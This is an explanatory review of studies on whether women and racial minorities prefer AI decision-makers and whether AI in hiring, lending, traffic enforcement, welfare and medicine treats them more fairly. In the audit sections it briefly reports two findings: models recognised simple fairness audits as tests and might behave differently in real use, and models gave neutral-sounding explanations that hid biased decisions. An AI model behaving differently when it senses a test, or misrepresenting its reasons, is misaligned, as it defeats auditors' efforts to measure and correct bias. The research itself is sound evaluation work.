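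| Rating of the biased algorithm | White, without the text | White, with it | Other groups, without the text | Other groups, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its scores are fair | −1.3 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Its process is fair | −1.1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| It treats applicants with respect | −1.3 | −1.6 | −1.3 | −1.0 |
| I trust it | −1.3 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −1.3 |

Reading about injustice made white participants more negative about the algorithm and other participants less negative, even though the algorithm discriminated against Black applicants. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant on all four measures, although the rise in trust among participants who were not white could be due to chance. Those participants also became less likely to say the company should stop using the algorithm.

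Every average is still below zero, so the results don't show that disadvantaged people like discriminatory algorithms. Only 127 of the 344 people in the "other groups" category identified as Black, and a similar number were Asian, so the algorithm did not discriminate against many of the people the researchers classed as disadvantaged. Lima and colleagues report that their main findings are consistent when they use more detailed racial categories.

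One explanation Lima and colleagues offer is a contrast effect. The text was about human employers, which may have made an algorithm look better by comparison, much as asking about human recruiters first did in Stoeckel and colleagues' survey. Alternatively, White participants may not have thought about the harm to Black applicants until they were reminded that racial injustice exists.

The text did not change how much racial injustice participants believed there was. Across the whole sample, people who believed more strongly in systemic injustice thought the algorithm was less fair and trusted it less. This seems to conflict with Wu's finding that blaming external causes makes algorithms more attractive. Both results could hold if people who see systemic injustice favour algorithms over biased humans only until they learn that a particular algorithm also discriminates.

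### Anger after discrimination

People might also prefer AI because they find bad treatment from a machine easier to bear. The research on this mostly measures reactions to decisions already made, so it supports the explanation only if people foresee how they will feel.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, published in 2023, reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, because they thought machines lack the motivation to be prejudiced. As Lima and colleagues describe it, 2021 research by Bonezzi and Ostinelli suggests that people also believe algorithms apply rules without considering who they are judging.

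Moritz and Wehner's management experiment fits this pattern, since a report of bias lowered ratings of a manager far more than ratings of an algorithm. *For Me or Against Me?* also found that people react less negatively to an unfavourable decision about themselves when it comes from AI, because they assume the AI decided more fairly.

However, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports almost the opposite. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought that sexism motivated an algorithm more than it motivated a human who took the same discriminatory action. This was a conference poster, and attributing sexism to an algorithm is not the same as being outraged by it, so the larger set of studies is better evidence about anger. But the poster casts doubt on the explanation given in those studies, because its participants were willing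 to attribute prejudice to a machine.

There is less evidence on whether disadvantaged groups react in the same way. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *When fairness feels different* describes an experiment in which managers who used algorithms treated participants unfairly. Women were consistently less likely than men to feel unfairly treated or betrayed, although their treatment was just as unfair. The study was not designed to compare the sexes. Women may have trusted the algorithms more, or been more used to unfair treatment at work.

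*Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi, 2026) suggests why members of such groups sometimes do get angry. In an analysis of existing data and four experiments, members of legally protected groups, such as racial minorities, responded more negatively to a discriminatory algorithm when they thought it sorted people into social categories as humans do. So their tolerance seems to depend on seeing the algorithm as different from a prejudiced person. *Questioning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly notes that people's general appreciation of algorithms can easily turn into aversion.

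This could matter for language models, which communicate much more like people than scoring formulas do. Someone who thinks a chatbot notices their foreign name or dialect, and judges them for it, might resent its decision as much as a human's. Most of the research on anger concerns algorithms in general, so this possibility still needs to be tested.

### Algorithms that ignore race and sex

If people dislike being sorted into groups, they should prefer an algorithm that ignores group membership to one that uses it, even if it is used to help disadvantaged applicants. Morse and colleagues tested this in the study behind Northeastern University's report on "blind" hiring algorithms. They asked 575 Americans in full-time jobs to imagine finding a suitable vacancy at a company that used AI to screen applicants. All participants read that the company had designed its algorithms to be fair, and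 three of the four groups of participants also read how.

| What the notice added | Fairness of the procedure (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.35 |
| The algorithms ignore race, sex, age and similar traits | 3.57 |
| They give all Black and white applicants similar chances of an interview | 3.31 |
| They give qualified Black and white applicants similar chances of an interview | 3.39 |

Only the blind algorithm scored clearly higher than one with no further explanation. Actively checking for unequal results made no clear difference, although it addresses discrimination more directly than blinding does. Participants who read about the checks were not significantly more likely than the first group to say that the algorithms ensured equal outcomes or opportunities, so they may not have understood what the checks involved.

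The blind algorithm's advantage was significant among women and non-binary people, whom the researchers analysed together, but not among men. This fits the idea that a blind algorithm appeals most to people who expect to lose from being identified. But an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if it is the same size in both, and the sample was too small to tell whether it differed. Interest in applying for the job barely changed, from 2.86 to 2.97 on a 5-point scale.

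Morse and colleagues compared algorithms only with one another, so their results do not show that anyone would choose a blind algorithm over a human. Dargnies and colleagues included a human manager and found that more workers chose the algorithm when it ignored sex. That finding, along with Boring and colleagues' results on résumés that hid applicants' sex from human recruiters, suggests that some of the apparent preference for AI is a preference for not being identified.

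### Reasons to want a human

Another explanation is that people fear AI will ignore unusual circumstances that a human might consider. Morse and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Newman and colleagues in which people thought algorithmic personnel decisions were unfair because algorithms could not judge a person as a whole. This fear should matter most to people in unusual circumstances, and least when the decision is simple, such as whether a car crossed on red. This explanation fits the parents' written comments best, and plausibly explains welfare claimants' reluctance too.

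People who want to explain themselves don't always need a human to make the decision. In Robertson and colleagues' survey, offering a counsellor who would listen made an AI clinic more attractive, even though the AI still did all the analysis.

The other explanation is that people hope for leniency. A human can bend a rule, respond to charm or give someone the benefit of the doubt. One of Claudy and colleagues' participants chose the human because "the machine doesn't take into account my charm". People who expect to make a good impression have a selfish reason to avoid an impartial evaluator. When participants imagined being respected in their industry, four out of five chose the human manager.

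Some algorithm aversion among advantaged people may come from expecting humans to treat them well. Claudy and colleagues suggest that people with more status and influence may resist AI for this reason. This explanation would fit the digital-interview experiments, in which people who had faced little discrimination disliked the algorithm most. It would also fit Bol and colleagues' finding that, in a shared office, employees with more social intelligence had a stronger preference for human evaluation.

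Disadvantaged people can hope for leniency too, but perhaps mainly from an in-group evaluator. Someone who wants their circumstances considered should prefer any attentive human to AI, while someone who hopes for leniency should prefer only a human who is likely to be on their side. In Gaozhao and Wright's welfare experiment, Black respondents clearly preferred Black reviewers to an algorithm but had no clear preference between the algorithm and other reviewers. That fits the leniency explanation better, though respondents may also have expected a Black reviewer to understand their circumstances better, or have valued being represented. The less educated parents favoured counsellors without knowing anything about the counsellors' backgrounds, which fits the wish to have circumstances considered.

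Most of these experiments would show the same gap whether participants wanted leniency from an in-group evaluator or feared bias from an out-group one. Either could explain why women prefer AI to a man but not to a woman. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to add an evaluator whose group the participant does not know. If women choose AI over this evaluator about as often as they choose it over a woman, the gap comes from fear of bias by men. If they choose it about as often as they do over a man, the gap comes from wanting leniency from women.

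### How the explanations compare

The table compares each explanation with the results from the five groups of studies. An explanation "fits" if the results go in the direction it predicts, which doesn't show that it caused them.

| Explanation | Women applying for jobs | People who have faced discrimination | Black Americans and officials | Patients | Claimants and parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
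| AI seems impartial | Partly: weak link with perceived objectivity | Poor fit: they did not see AI as less biased than others did | Partly: fits the camera, not the welfare algorithm | Partly: fits the hospital choice, not the diagnosis survey | Poor fit for parents, untested for claimants |
| Distrust of a particular human | Fits: preference varied with the evaluator's sex | Partly: they rated human evaluation lower | Fits: preference varied with the official's race | Poor fit: trust in one's own doctor mattered little | Untested |
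| Blaming society for inequality | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly: fits the Singapore students | Partly: fits liberal parents' view of requests, not of counsellors |
| Less anger at AI | Partly: workers perceived less discrimination by an algorithm | Fits: reported bias hurt the manager's ratings more | Untested | Untested | Untested: no comparison with a biased human |
| AI ignores race and sex | Fits: hiding sex made women readier to apply | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
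| AI misses unusual circumstances | Untested | Partly: some workers raised this worry | Possible for welfare, untested | Partly: an offer to listen made AI more attractive | Fits parents' comments, indirect for claimants |
| Hope of leniency from a human | Fits: most women chose a female evaluator over AI | Untested | Fits: Black respondents preferred Black reviewers to AI | Untested | Untested |

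## Whether AI decision-makers treat these groups more fairly

Some people prefer AI because they think it will treat them more fairly than a human would. Whether they are right depends on both the AI and the human, and the answer differs across hiring, lending, traffic enforcement, welfare and medicine.

### How human employers treat applicants

Researchers measure bias in hiring by sending employers invented applications that differ only in details such as the name. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 of them to 108 of the largest US companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. There was no significant average gap between men and women, but some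 companies favoured men and others favoured women.

Hiring discrimination also varies by type of job. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. In management jobs, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men got 18% to 28% fewer callbacks than White men with equivalent applications. A Black man had to apply for about seven management jobs to get as many callbacks as a White man got from five. The gap between Black and White men's callback rates was 5.1 percentage points in management jobs, but 1.7 points in office and administrative jobs.

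Braun and colleagues attribute this to how much employers rely on their own judgment. They randomly gave some applicants extra credentials, such as programming and data-analysis skills. In jobs where employers can screen applicants on objective criteria, two of these credentials each narrowed the gap with White men by about four points. In jobs that depend more on judgment, the credentials helped White men as much as everyone else, so the gap remained. Women and Black applicants therefore have the most reason to avoid a human evaluator in jobs where "fit" matters a lot, although these data are about ten years old.

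### How language models treat the same kind of applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models. They wrote pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White, and asked each model whether to call the candidate for a phone screening. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for real entry-level vacancies.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. It accepted only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. The difference is 2.1% of all pairs, about the same gap as Kline and colleagues found among human employers. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap.

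Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models showed little bias in a simple hiring test with an instruction not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a real company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

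Models can also react to race and sex when the prompt states them. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate applicants for an operations manager job from 0 to 100. The models rated Black applicants and women slightly higher than White applicants and men with the same experience.

| Who judged the applications | Black compared with White applicants | Women compared with men |
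|---|---|---|
| Large US companies (Kline and colleagues) | 2.1 points lower | No significant average gap |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 (Gao and colleagues) | 2.1 points lower | 1.9 points lower |
| Models from 2024 to 2026 (Gao and colleagues) | From no clear gap to 3.0 points higher | From no clear gap to 5.8 points higher |
| Models given realistic details (Karvonen and Marks) | Higher, by up to 12% | Higher, by up to 12% |
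| Models told race and sex (Chupilkin) | 1.1 rating points higher | 0.4 rating points higher |

The rows use different measures, so only the directions of their results are directly comparable. For example, a gap in ratings may not change any decisions, and Chupilkin's ratings for this job averaged 95 out of 100.

These recent audits suggest that many current models aren't biased against Black applicants and women, as some human employers are. But favoring one group puts others at a disadvantage. In Chupilkin's experiment, White men without a degree got the lowest average ratings, 3.7 points below Black women with a degree. Having a degree affected ratings more than either race or sex did, although the applicants had the same experience and met every essential requirement. Less educated applicants, who are also disadvantaged in many settings, may therefore benefit less from these models.

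### Why audits of language models disagree

Other audits have found bias against women and minorities. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which models gave worse advice for names associated with women and racial minorities, and the worst for names associated with Black women. Another found that models favoured White over Hispanic applicants in hiring emails, though the pattern depended on the prompt.

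The age of the model is one possible reason for the conflict. Gao and colleagues argue that developers reversed the earlier bias by training models to behave better. But their evidence of the earlier bias comes from one 2023 model, and other researchers found favouritism towards women and minorities that same year.

A model's judgments can also depend on how race is signalled. Chupilkin cites research in which models described Black people favourably when the prompt named their race, but judged people who wrote in African American English more harshly. An audit that changes only names would miss this. Combining groups can also hide bias, since one earlier audit found that models gave lower scores specifically to Black men.

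Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question could explain the disagreement. They made 40,726 requests across hiring, lending and medical triage, asking five recent models to rate candidates one at a time, make yes-or-no decisions and rank candidates in groups of four. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant demographic difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the models' shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by only about 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance.

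A candidate's place in the list mattered at least as much as their name. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by about a tenth of a position on average. The effect is small, but it could harm a group if an employer's system listed that group's members last, for instance because it sorted candidates by postcode.

Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what each request was for. When the candidates were identical apart from a name or another irrelevant detail, the models called the request a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the candidates also differed in quality, that fell to 2%. Simple audits may therefore be obvious tests, and models could behave differently in real use.

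Most of these audits tested general-purpose models with prompts that researchers wrote. Commercial hiring products may use other models, add their own scoring rules or learn from an employer's past decisions. According to Gao and colleagues, a US judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells widely used screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated.

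### Automated lenders and pandemic loans

The best evidence that automation can reduce racial gaps in lending comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small US businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders handled the loans, but the government fully guaranteed them and based their size on a firm's payroll. Lenders therefore couldn't justify refusing a firm by citing the risk of default.

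Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, found that fintech lenders, online companies with highly automated systems, made 17.4% of all the loans studied but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms. Their systems mostly checked documents such as payroll records rather than predicting who would repay.

Some small banks automated their processing during the programme, which allowed a more direct test. Before automation, 4.4% of their loans went to Black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks. Part of the increase came from serving smaller firms and new areas. After Howell and colleagues accounted for such differences, the effect was still 4.3 points, and it was larger in places with more racial hostility.

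They also studied about 280,000 completed applications that an online marketplace sent almost at random to different lenders. Traditional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give a loan to a Black-owned firm than to a similar firm with other owners. Fintech lenders showed no gap.

By contrast, Chernenko, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) found in *Applications or Approvals* that banks were 7.4 percentage points less likely to approve Black-owned firms than similar White-owned firms, and fintechs were 8.4 points less likely. Black-owned firms got more of their loans from fintechs because they applied to them more often. The data came from a Federal Reserve survey of over 15,000 small businesses.

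Paperwork may explain the conflict. The marketplace had checked that applications were complete before sending them to lenders, while the survey included firms that struggled with the documents. Chernenko and colleagues suggest that automation removes loan officers' prejudice but also their help. If so, automated lenders would be fairer to owners whose documents are in order, but not necessarily to those who need advice.

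The survey also offers rare evidence of real-life preferences. Black-owned firms were 7.8 percentage points more likely than similar White-owned firms to apply to fintechs, and the gap was 17.6 points in counties with high levels of racial bias. With real money at stake, Black owners' preference for fintechs seems to depend on the level of local bias. But some owners may have applied to banks first and been discouraged there, and others may have found the online process easier.

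### Mortgages and personal loans

Mortgage lending has less human bias for AI to avoid. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential US records, mainly from 2018 and 2019. Lenders rejected about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Differences in credit scores, debts and other financial risks explained most of the gap, leaving about 2 percentage points unexplained for Black applicants and 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A comparable study from the 1990s found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

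Automated systems that could not use race also approved Black and Hispanic applicants less often, because those applicants had lower credit scores and larger debts on average. Past discrimination in jobs or education may have contributed to those differences, and ignoring race does not correct them.

Evidence is mixed on whether online mortgage lenders are fairer. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* describes older research in which in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear advantage for fintech lenders in newer data. Gies College of Business (2025) reports on a study of mortgages between 2018 and 2023 that similarly found no type of lender consistently eliminated minority borrowers' disadvantages.

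An algorithm that ignores sex can also be unfair to women. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a US platform that automated approval and pricing. If a lender estimates risk correctly, loans to each group should earn similar profits, because riskier borrowers pay more interest. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, less than loans to any other racial group, so they got relatively good terms for their risk.

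Coots and colleagues traced these gaps to errors in predicting risk. A model that couldn't use sex overestimated how often women would default. Including sex would have corrected this, but US fair-lending law forbids it. The sex-blind hiring algorithm in Dargnies and colleagues' experiment similarly worked against women. People who prefer blind algorithms because they seem fairer can therefore get worse outcomes from them. The lending study didn't compare the model with human loan officers, though, so it can't show whether women would have got better terms from a person.

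Language models might replace some of these systems. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that one model approved 27.3% of mortgage applications with typically White names and 27.1% of those with typically Black names, a difference that could easily be chance. But the applications were invented, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would treat a bank's real customers.

### Traffic cameras and police stops

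The Chicago comparison mentioned earlier, in which police stops fell much more heavily on Black drivers than camera tickets did, comes from *Racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used mobile phone location data from about 46 million trips to estimate who drove on each road. On roads where half of drivers were White, White drivers got about half of the camera tickets but under 20% of the stops.

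According to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*, police reports record each driver's race, but the researchers had to estimate the race of drivers ticketed by cameras from the neighbourhood where the city mailed the ticket. If Black drivers got more tickets than their White neighbours, this method would miss it. Even so, measurement error is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in police stops.

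The researchers say cameras have no racial bias in an article for general readers, *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*. They are more cautious in their paper, because Black drivers got slightly more camera tickets than their share of traffic would predict. One of them told UIC Today that the reason was unclear and might involve something they had not measured, such as drivers' ages.

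A network of speed cameras can also burden one group more even when each camera treats every passing driver alike. Suppose a city has two cameras, and 10,000 drivers pass each one. One is on a wide road near a motorway, where 80% of drivers are Black and 4% of all drivers speed. The other is on a narrow street, where 20% are Black and 1% speed. On each road, Black and White drivers are equally likely to speed.

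| | Wide road | Narrow street | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black drivers | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| All tickets | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Tickets to Black drivers | 320 | 20 | 340 |

Half of the drivers are Black, but Black drivers get 68% of the tickets. Neither camera is biased against the drivers who pass it. The difference comes from where the city put the cameras and how it designed the roads.

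Something similar may happen in Chicago. Between 2015 and 2019, drivers from mostly Black ZIP codes committed 38% of the violations that cameras recorded, although those areas had 27% of the city's households, according to Streetsblog Chicago (2022). *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, a study of the city's programme, found that cameras closer to freeways issued more tickets. The causes are disputed. Streetsblog Chicago argues that road width does not explain the racial gap.

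The same fine also hurts a poor household more than a rich one, especially once late fees increase it, and this matters more as the camera network grows. Chicago Crusader's *New speed cameras add tickets as many struggle with paying fines* reports that Chicago is adding 50 speed cameras in 2026, for a total of 212. A driver may reasonably prefer a camera to a police stop and still object to having so many cameras nearby.

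### Failures in welfare and medicine

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a simple rule to accuse benefit claimants of owing money. The government calculated people's average fortnightly income from their annual tax records and compared it with what they had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, claimants had to prove that their reports were right or repay the difference in benefits.

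The rule failed for people with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

In 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people under an automated scheme. Before the scheme, staff had sometimes averaged income, but they could also ask employers for payroll records. Automation removed much of that checking and greatly increased the number of demands. This supports the explanation that claimants are reluctant to use AI because a person can take unusual circumstances into account.

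The government stopped relying on averages alone in 2019 and later promised refunds. A public inquiry recommended in 2023 that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules.

A 2019 paper in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used US algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score.

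Doctors could override the algorithm, but they corrected only a small part of the problem. Changing the algorithm to predict both patients' health and their costs worked much better. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this with the developer and reduced the measured bias by 84%. In 2024 the US government issued a rule requiring healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

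Newer language models may not have the same flaw, because they don't rank patients by predicted cost unless asked to. Vohra and Ravikiran's triage test found no significant racial gap in the models' results, but it could have missed a small one in how they ranked patients. It also didn't test doctors, so it can't show whether doctors or the models would be fairer.

### Why affected people can rarely check

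People usually see the decision about themselves but not how the system treats others. In Braun and colleagues' study, the figures for management jobs imply callback rates of about 18% for White men and 13% for Black men. A Black man who applied for 50 such jobs would expect six or seven callbacks, compared with nine for an equally qualified White man. Chance often produces a difference that large, so he couldn't tell from his own results whether employers had discriminated. This may be why Humber, Pappoe and Pantoja-Benavides (2026), in *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap*, interviewed people of colour who believe that AI affected their chances of getting jobs, loans or housing. These interviews can show how people experience the systems, but not whether the systems treated them worse than others.

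An explanation of a decision isn't enough to show whether it was biased. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, and that their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. Even seeing many decisions may not be enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024) describes an experiment in which people reviewed an algorithm's scores for job applicants. When the scores were biased, about 60% of participants did not notice.

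Human bias is just as hard for an applicant to see as AI bias, but AI is easier to test repeatedly. An auditor can give a model the same application thousands of times, changing only the name, while Kline and colleagues had to send out tens of thousands of applications to learn how human employers behave. But the auditor needs access to the system the organisation actually uses.

A useful disclosure would specify what the system decides, which version is in use and what role humans play. It would include how many people in each group applied, how many succeeded and how many mistakes the system made about each group, along with the same figures for the human process it replaced. It should also include results for combinations of groups, such as Black men, since an average for all men or all Black applicants can hide how Black men are treated.

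Comparing groups' success rates alone can mislead. If a lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants, the gap could come from discrimination or from differences in applicants' finances. Coots and colleagues needed repayment records to find that women were paying too much on the platform they studied.

The disclosure should also include tests that change names or other signs of race and sex, run with the organisation's own prompts and settings. It should give the smallest gap those tests could detect, because a test of 50 applications could easily miss a bias that affects thousands of people. For cameras, the public would need the number of tickets and the amount of traffic at each location, and the reason for putting a camera there.

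### Where the preference is well founded

Good evidence supports Black drivers who prefer cameras to police stops, at least in Chicago. That evidence does not show that camera locations are chosen fairly, and the choice of locations can burden their neighbourhoods even if each camera is neutral.

In hiring, women and Black applicants could plausibly be right to prefer AI for jobs where human judgment matters most. Human employers have treated them worse when filling such jobs, and most of the recent audits of language models find either no clear gap or an advantage for them. It is not known whether this holds for the products employers buy.

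Black business owners with complete paperwork had good reason to prefer automated lenders for pandemic loans. For mortgages, recent data provide little evidence that online lenders are fairer. For personal loans, the evidence that women paid too much comes from one platform and includes no human lenders, so it is still unclear whether automated or human lenders treat women more fairly.

Welfare claimants would have been wrong to expect fairer treatment from a system like Robodebt, and their caution about automation is reasonable. In medicine, it is unclear whether AI treats disadvantaged patients more fairly than doctors do. The best-documented algorithm disadvantaged Black patients, but the doctors using it did little to correct the problem, and newer systems still need to be compared directly with doctors.

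## Whose judgments should count in overseeing AI

Even complete data on how an AI decision-maker treats each group wouldn't settle whether an institution should use it, because someone still has to decide which failings are acceptable. The people the system judges are obvious people to consult. Most of the experiments on preferences give overseers only part of the information they need from these people, because participants were asked only who should make a decision.

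### Three questions about an AI decision-maker

Institutions could ask people any of these questions about a decision:

- Who should decide my case?
- What standard should the decision-maker follow?
- Was this decision acceptable?

Suppose three Black job applicants would all rather be judged by an AI than by a white manager. One wants the AI to ignore race. Another wants it to favour applicants from groups that employers have discriminated against. The third wants it to give qualified applicants of every race the same chance of an interview. The AI's designers can't tell from the applicants' shared preference for an AI how it should treat race.

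People can also agree on the standard but disagree about who should apply it. In Johnson and Zhang's study, parents agreed that tutors should go to the neediest students but disagreed about who should identify those students.

Someone who accepts the decision-maker and its standard can still object to a particular decision. A claimant may be happy for an AI to apply an income limit, then find that it counted a one-off payment as a regular wage. Another claimant may have wanted a human to decide but admit that the AI got the answer right.

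People asked who should decide are also usually asked about their own case, while an overseer has to choose for everyone. A woman might choose an algorithm for her own application because she expects the manager to be biased, but oppose a rule that imposes it on applicants who need to explain a gap in their work history.

### Disagreement about the standard

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* shows that groups can disagree about how an algorithm should treat people. In one experiment, 598 Americans read about an algorithm that recommended job applicants for interviews. In another, 595 read about one that recommended defendants for release on bail. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about how the algorithm treated people with similar qualifications or criminal records:

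- A "fair" algorithm was equally likely to recommend people from any group.
- An "affirmative" algorithm favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination.
- A "discriminatory" algorithm favoured groups that had historically had an advantage.

The remaining participants read nothing about how it treated groups. None of the descriptions named a group.

Participants in both experiments liked the fair algorithm best. In hiring, they rated the affirmative algorithm 1.2 points less fair than the fair one on a 7-point scale but 0.9 points fairer than the discriminatory one. For bail, they rated it 2.0 points less fair than the fair one and not significantly fairer than the discriminatory one.

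Racial groups differed in how they rated the affirmative algorithm for bail, but not clearly in how they rated the one for hiring. The table shows how much higher non-White participants rated the affirmative algorithm than White participants did, all on seven-point scales.

| Rating of the affirmative algorithm | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Trust | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| Objectivity | 0.02 | 1.06 |
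| Support for using it | 0.49 | 0.94 |

All four differences are statistically significant for bail, but none is for hiring. A rough calculation suggests that the contrast between bail and hiring is unlikely to be due to chance for trust and objectivity, but could be for fairness and support. White participants and others did not differ significantly in their views of the fair algorithm in either setting.

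The more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative hiring algorithm. Politics had no clear effect on how people rated the affirmative bail algorithm.

The researchers suggest that people's views on bail differed by race because Americans often discuss injustice in criminal justice in terms of race, while debates about hiring also cover sex and sexual orientation. Participants' answers fit this explanation. When asked which groups had been marginalised, 31% of people in the hiring experiment mentioned women or men, compared with 15% in the bail experiment. White participants were less likely than others to mention racial minorities in the bail experiment, but not in the hiring one. Bail also differs from hiring because releasing the wrong person can harm a third party, which may make people less willing to favour any group.

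The paper's published figures do not support its abstract's claim that liberals and racial minorities rated affirmative algorithms as positively as fair ones. The figures imply that participants who were not White rated the fair bail algorithm about 1.4 points fairer than the affirmative one, compared with about 2.3 points among White participants. Liberals rated the fair hiring algorithm more than a point fairer than the affirmative one. A court that introduced an affirmative bail algorithm could therefore expect less opposition from racial minorities than from White people, but it should not assume that minorities want one.

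The comparison also combines everyone who was not White into one group. When the researchers separated Black, Asian and other participants, most of the differences were not clearly significant, because each group was small.

Information about past discrimination did not resolve the disagreement. Some participants first read two paragraphs about how employers or courts had treated marginalised groups, but this did not significantly affect their ratings of any of the algorithms.

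### The argument for extra weight

If groups disagree about the standard, it matters whose views overseers listen to. One argument holds that the people an AI system affects most should have extra weight, meaning more influence than their share of the population would give them. It runs as follows:

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect their interests, and perhaps a bigger say when they have more at stake.
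2. People subject to a practice often know things about it that others miss.
3. Other people are bad at predicting their views.
4. So an average of the public's views, or of the views of raters chosen by an AI developer, leaves out judgments that matter.

The claim that affected people should have a say is about fairness, so it would hold even if they had no special knowledge. The claims about knowledge and prediction would matter even to an overseer who cared only about making good decisions. Someone can therefore reject part of the argument and still accept a weaker version of the conclusion.

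### A bigger say for people with more at stake

In political theory, the all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to Roman law and note that many people credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that the principle is appealing because people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can barely control. A claimant whose rent depends on a benefits system is in that position.

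Taken literally, the principle includes nearly everyone. According to Fung and Gray, Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them. Almost anyone might one day lose a job, fall ill or face a criminal charge, so this version would give everyone a say over AI in welfare, medicine and the courts, without giving any group extra weight.

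Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that people should have more say in a decision the more it affects them compared with others. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, each person loses two to one on the proposal that matters most to them, but they win it if votes are weighted by what people have at stake. Angell and Huseby base this on autonomy, the idea that people should be able to shape their own lives and, when a decision has to be collective, should at least help to make it.

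Advantaged people have stakes too. Taxpayers fund benefits, rival candidates compete for the same job, and a released defendant may hurt someone. Weighting judgments by stake counts all of these interests but gives more weight to the larger ones. A defendant may lose months of freedom, while each resident faces a small extra risk of crime. But many small stakes can add up to more than a few large ones, so this weighting doesn't guarantee that defendants' views will prevail. Advantaged and disadvantaged groups can also share priorities. In Bansak and Paulson's experiment, White and nonwhite respondents both put the most weight on preventing crime.

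The company that sells the AI is a more awkward case, because it may have millions of dollars at stake in a city's decision to keep it. Angell and Huseby accept that rich people will sometimes have more influence under their proposal, but they argue that a larger sum of money does not necessarily mean a stronger interest. They also think autonomy matters more to people who have little of it, so a poor family's interest in keeping its home could outweigh a company's interest in a contract.

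### Equal citizenship

Weighting by stake seems to conflict with the principle of one person, one vote. Angell and Huseby discuss a rival proposal by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. A benefits claimant could use most of her voting power on the benefits system, but a claimant who is also a tenant, a patient and a defendant would have to spread the same amount across four systems. Disadvantaged people often depend on several public institutions at once, so this form of equality could give the people most exposed to AI the least influence over each system.

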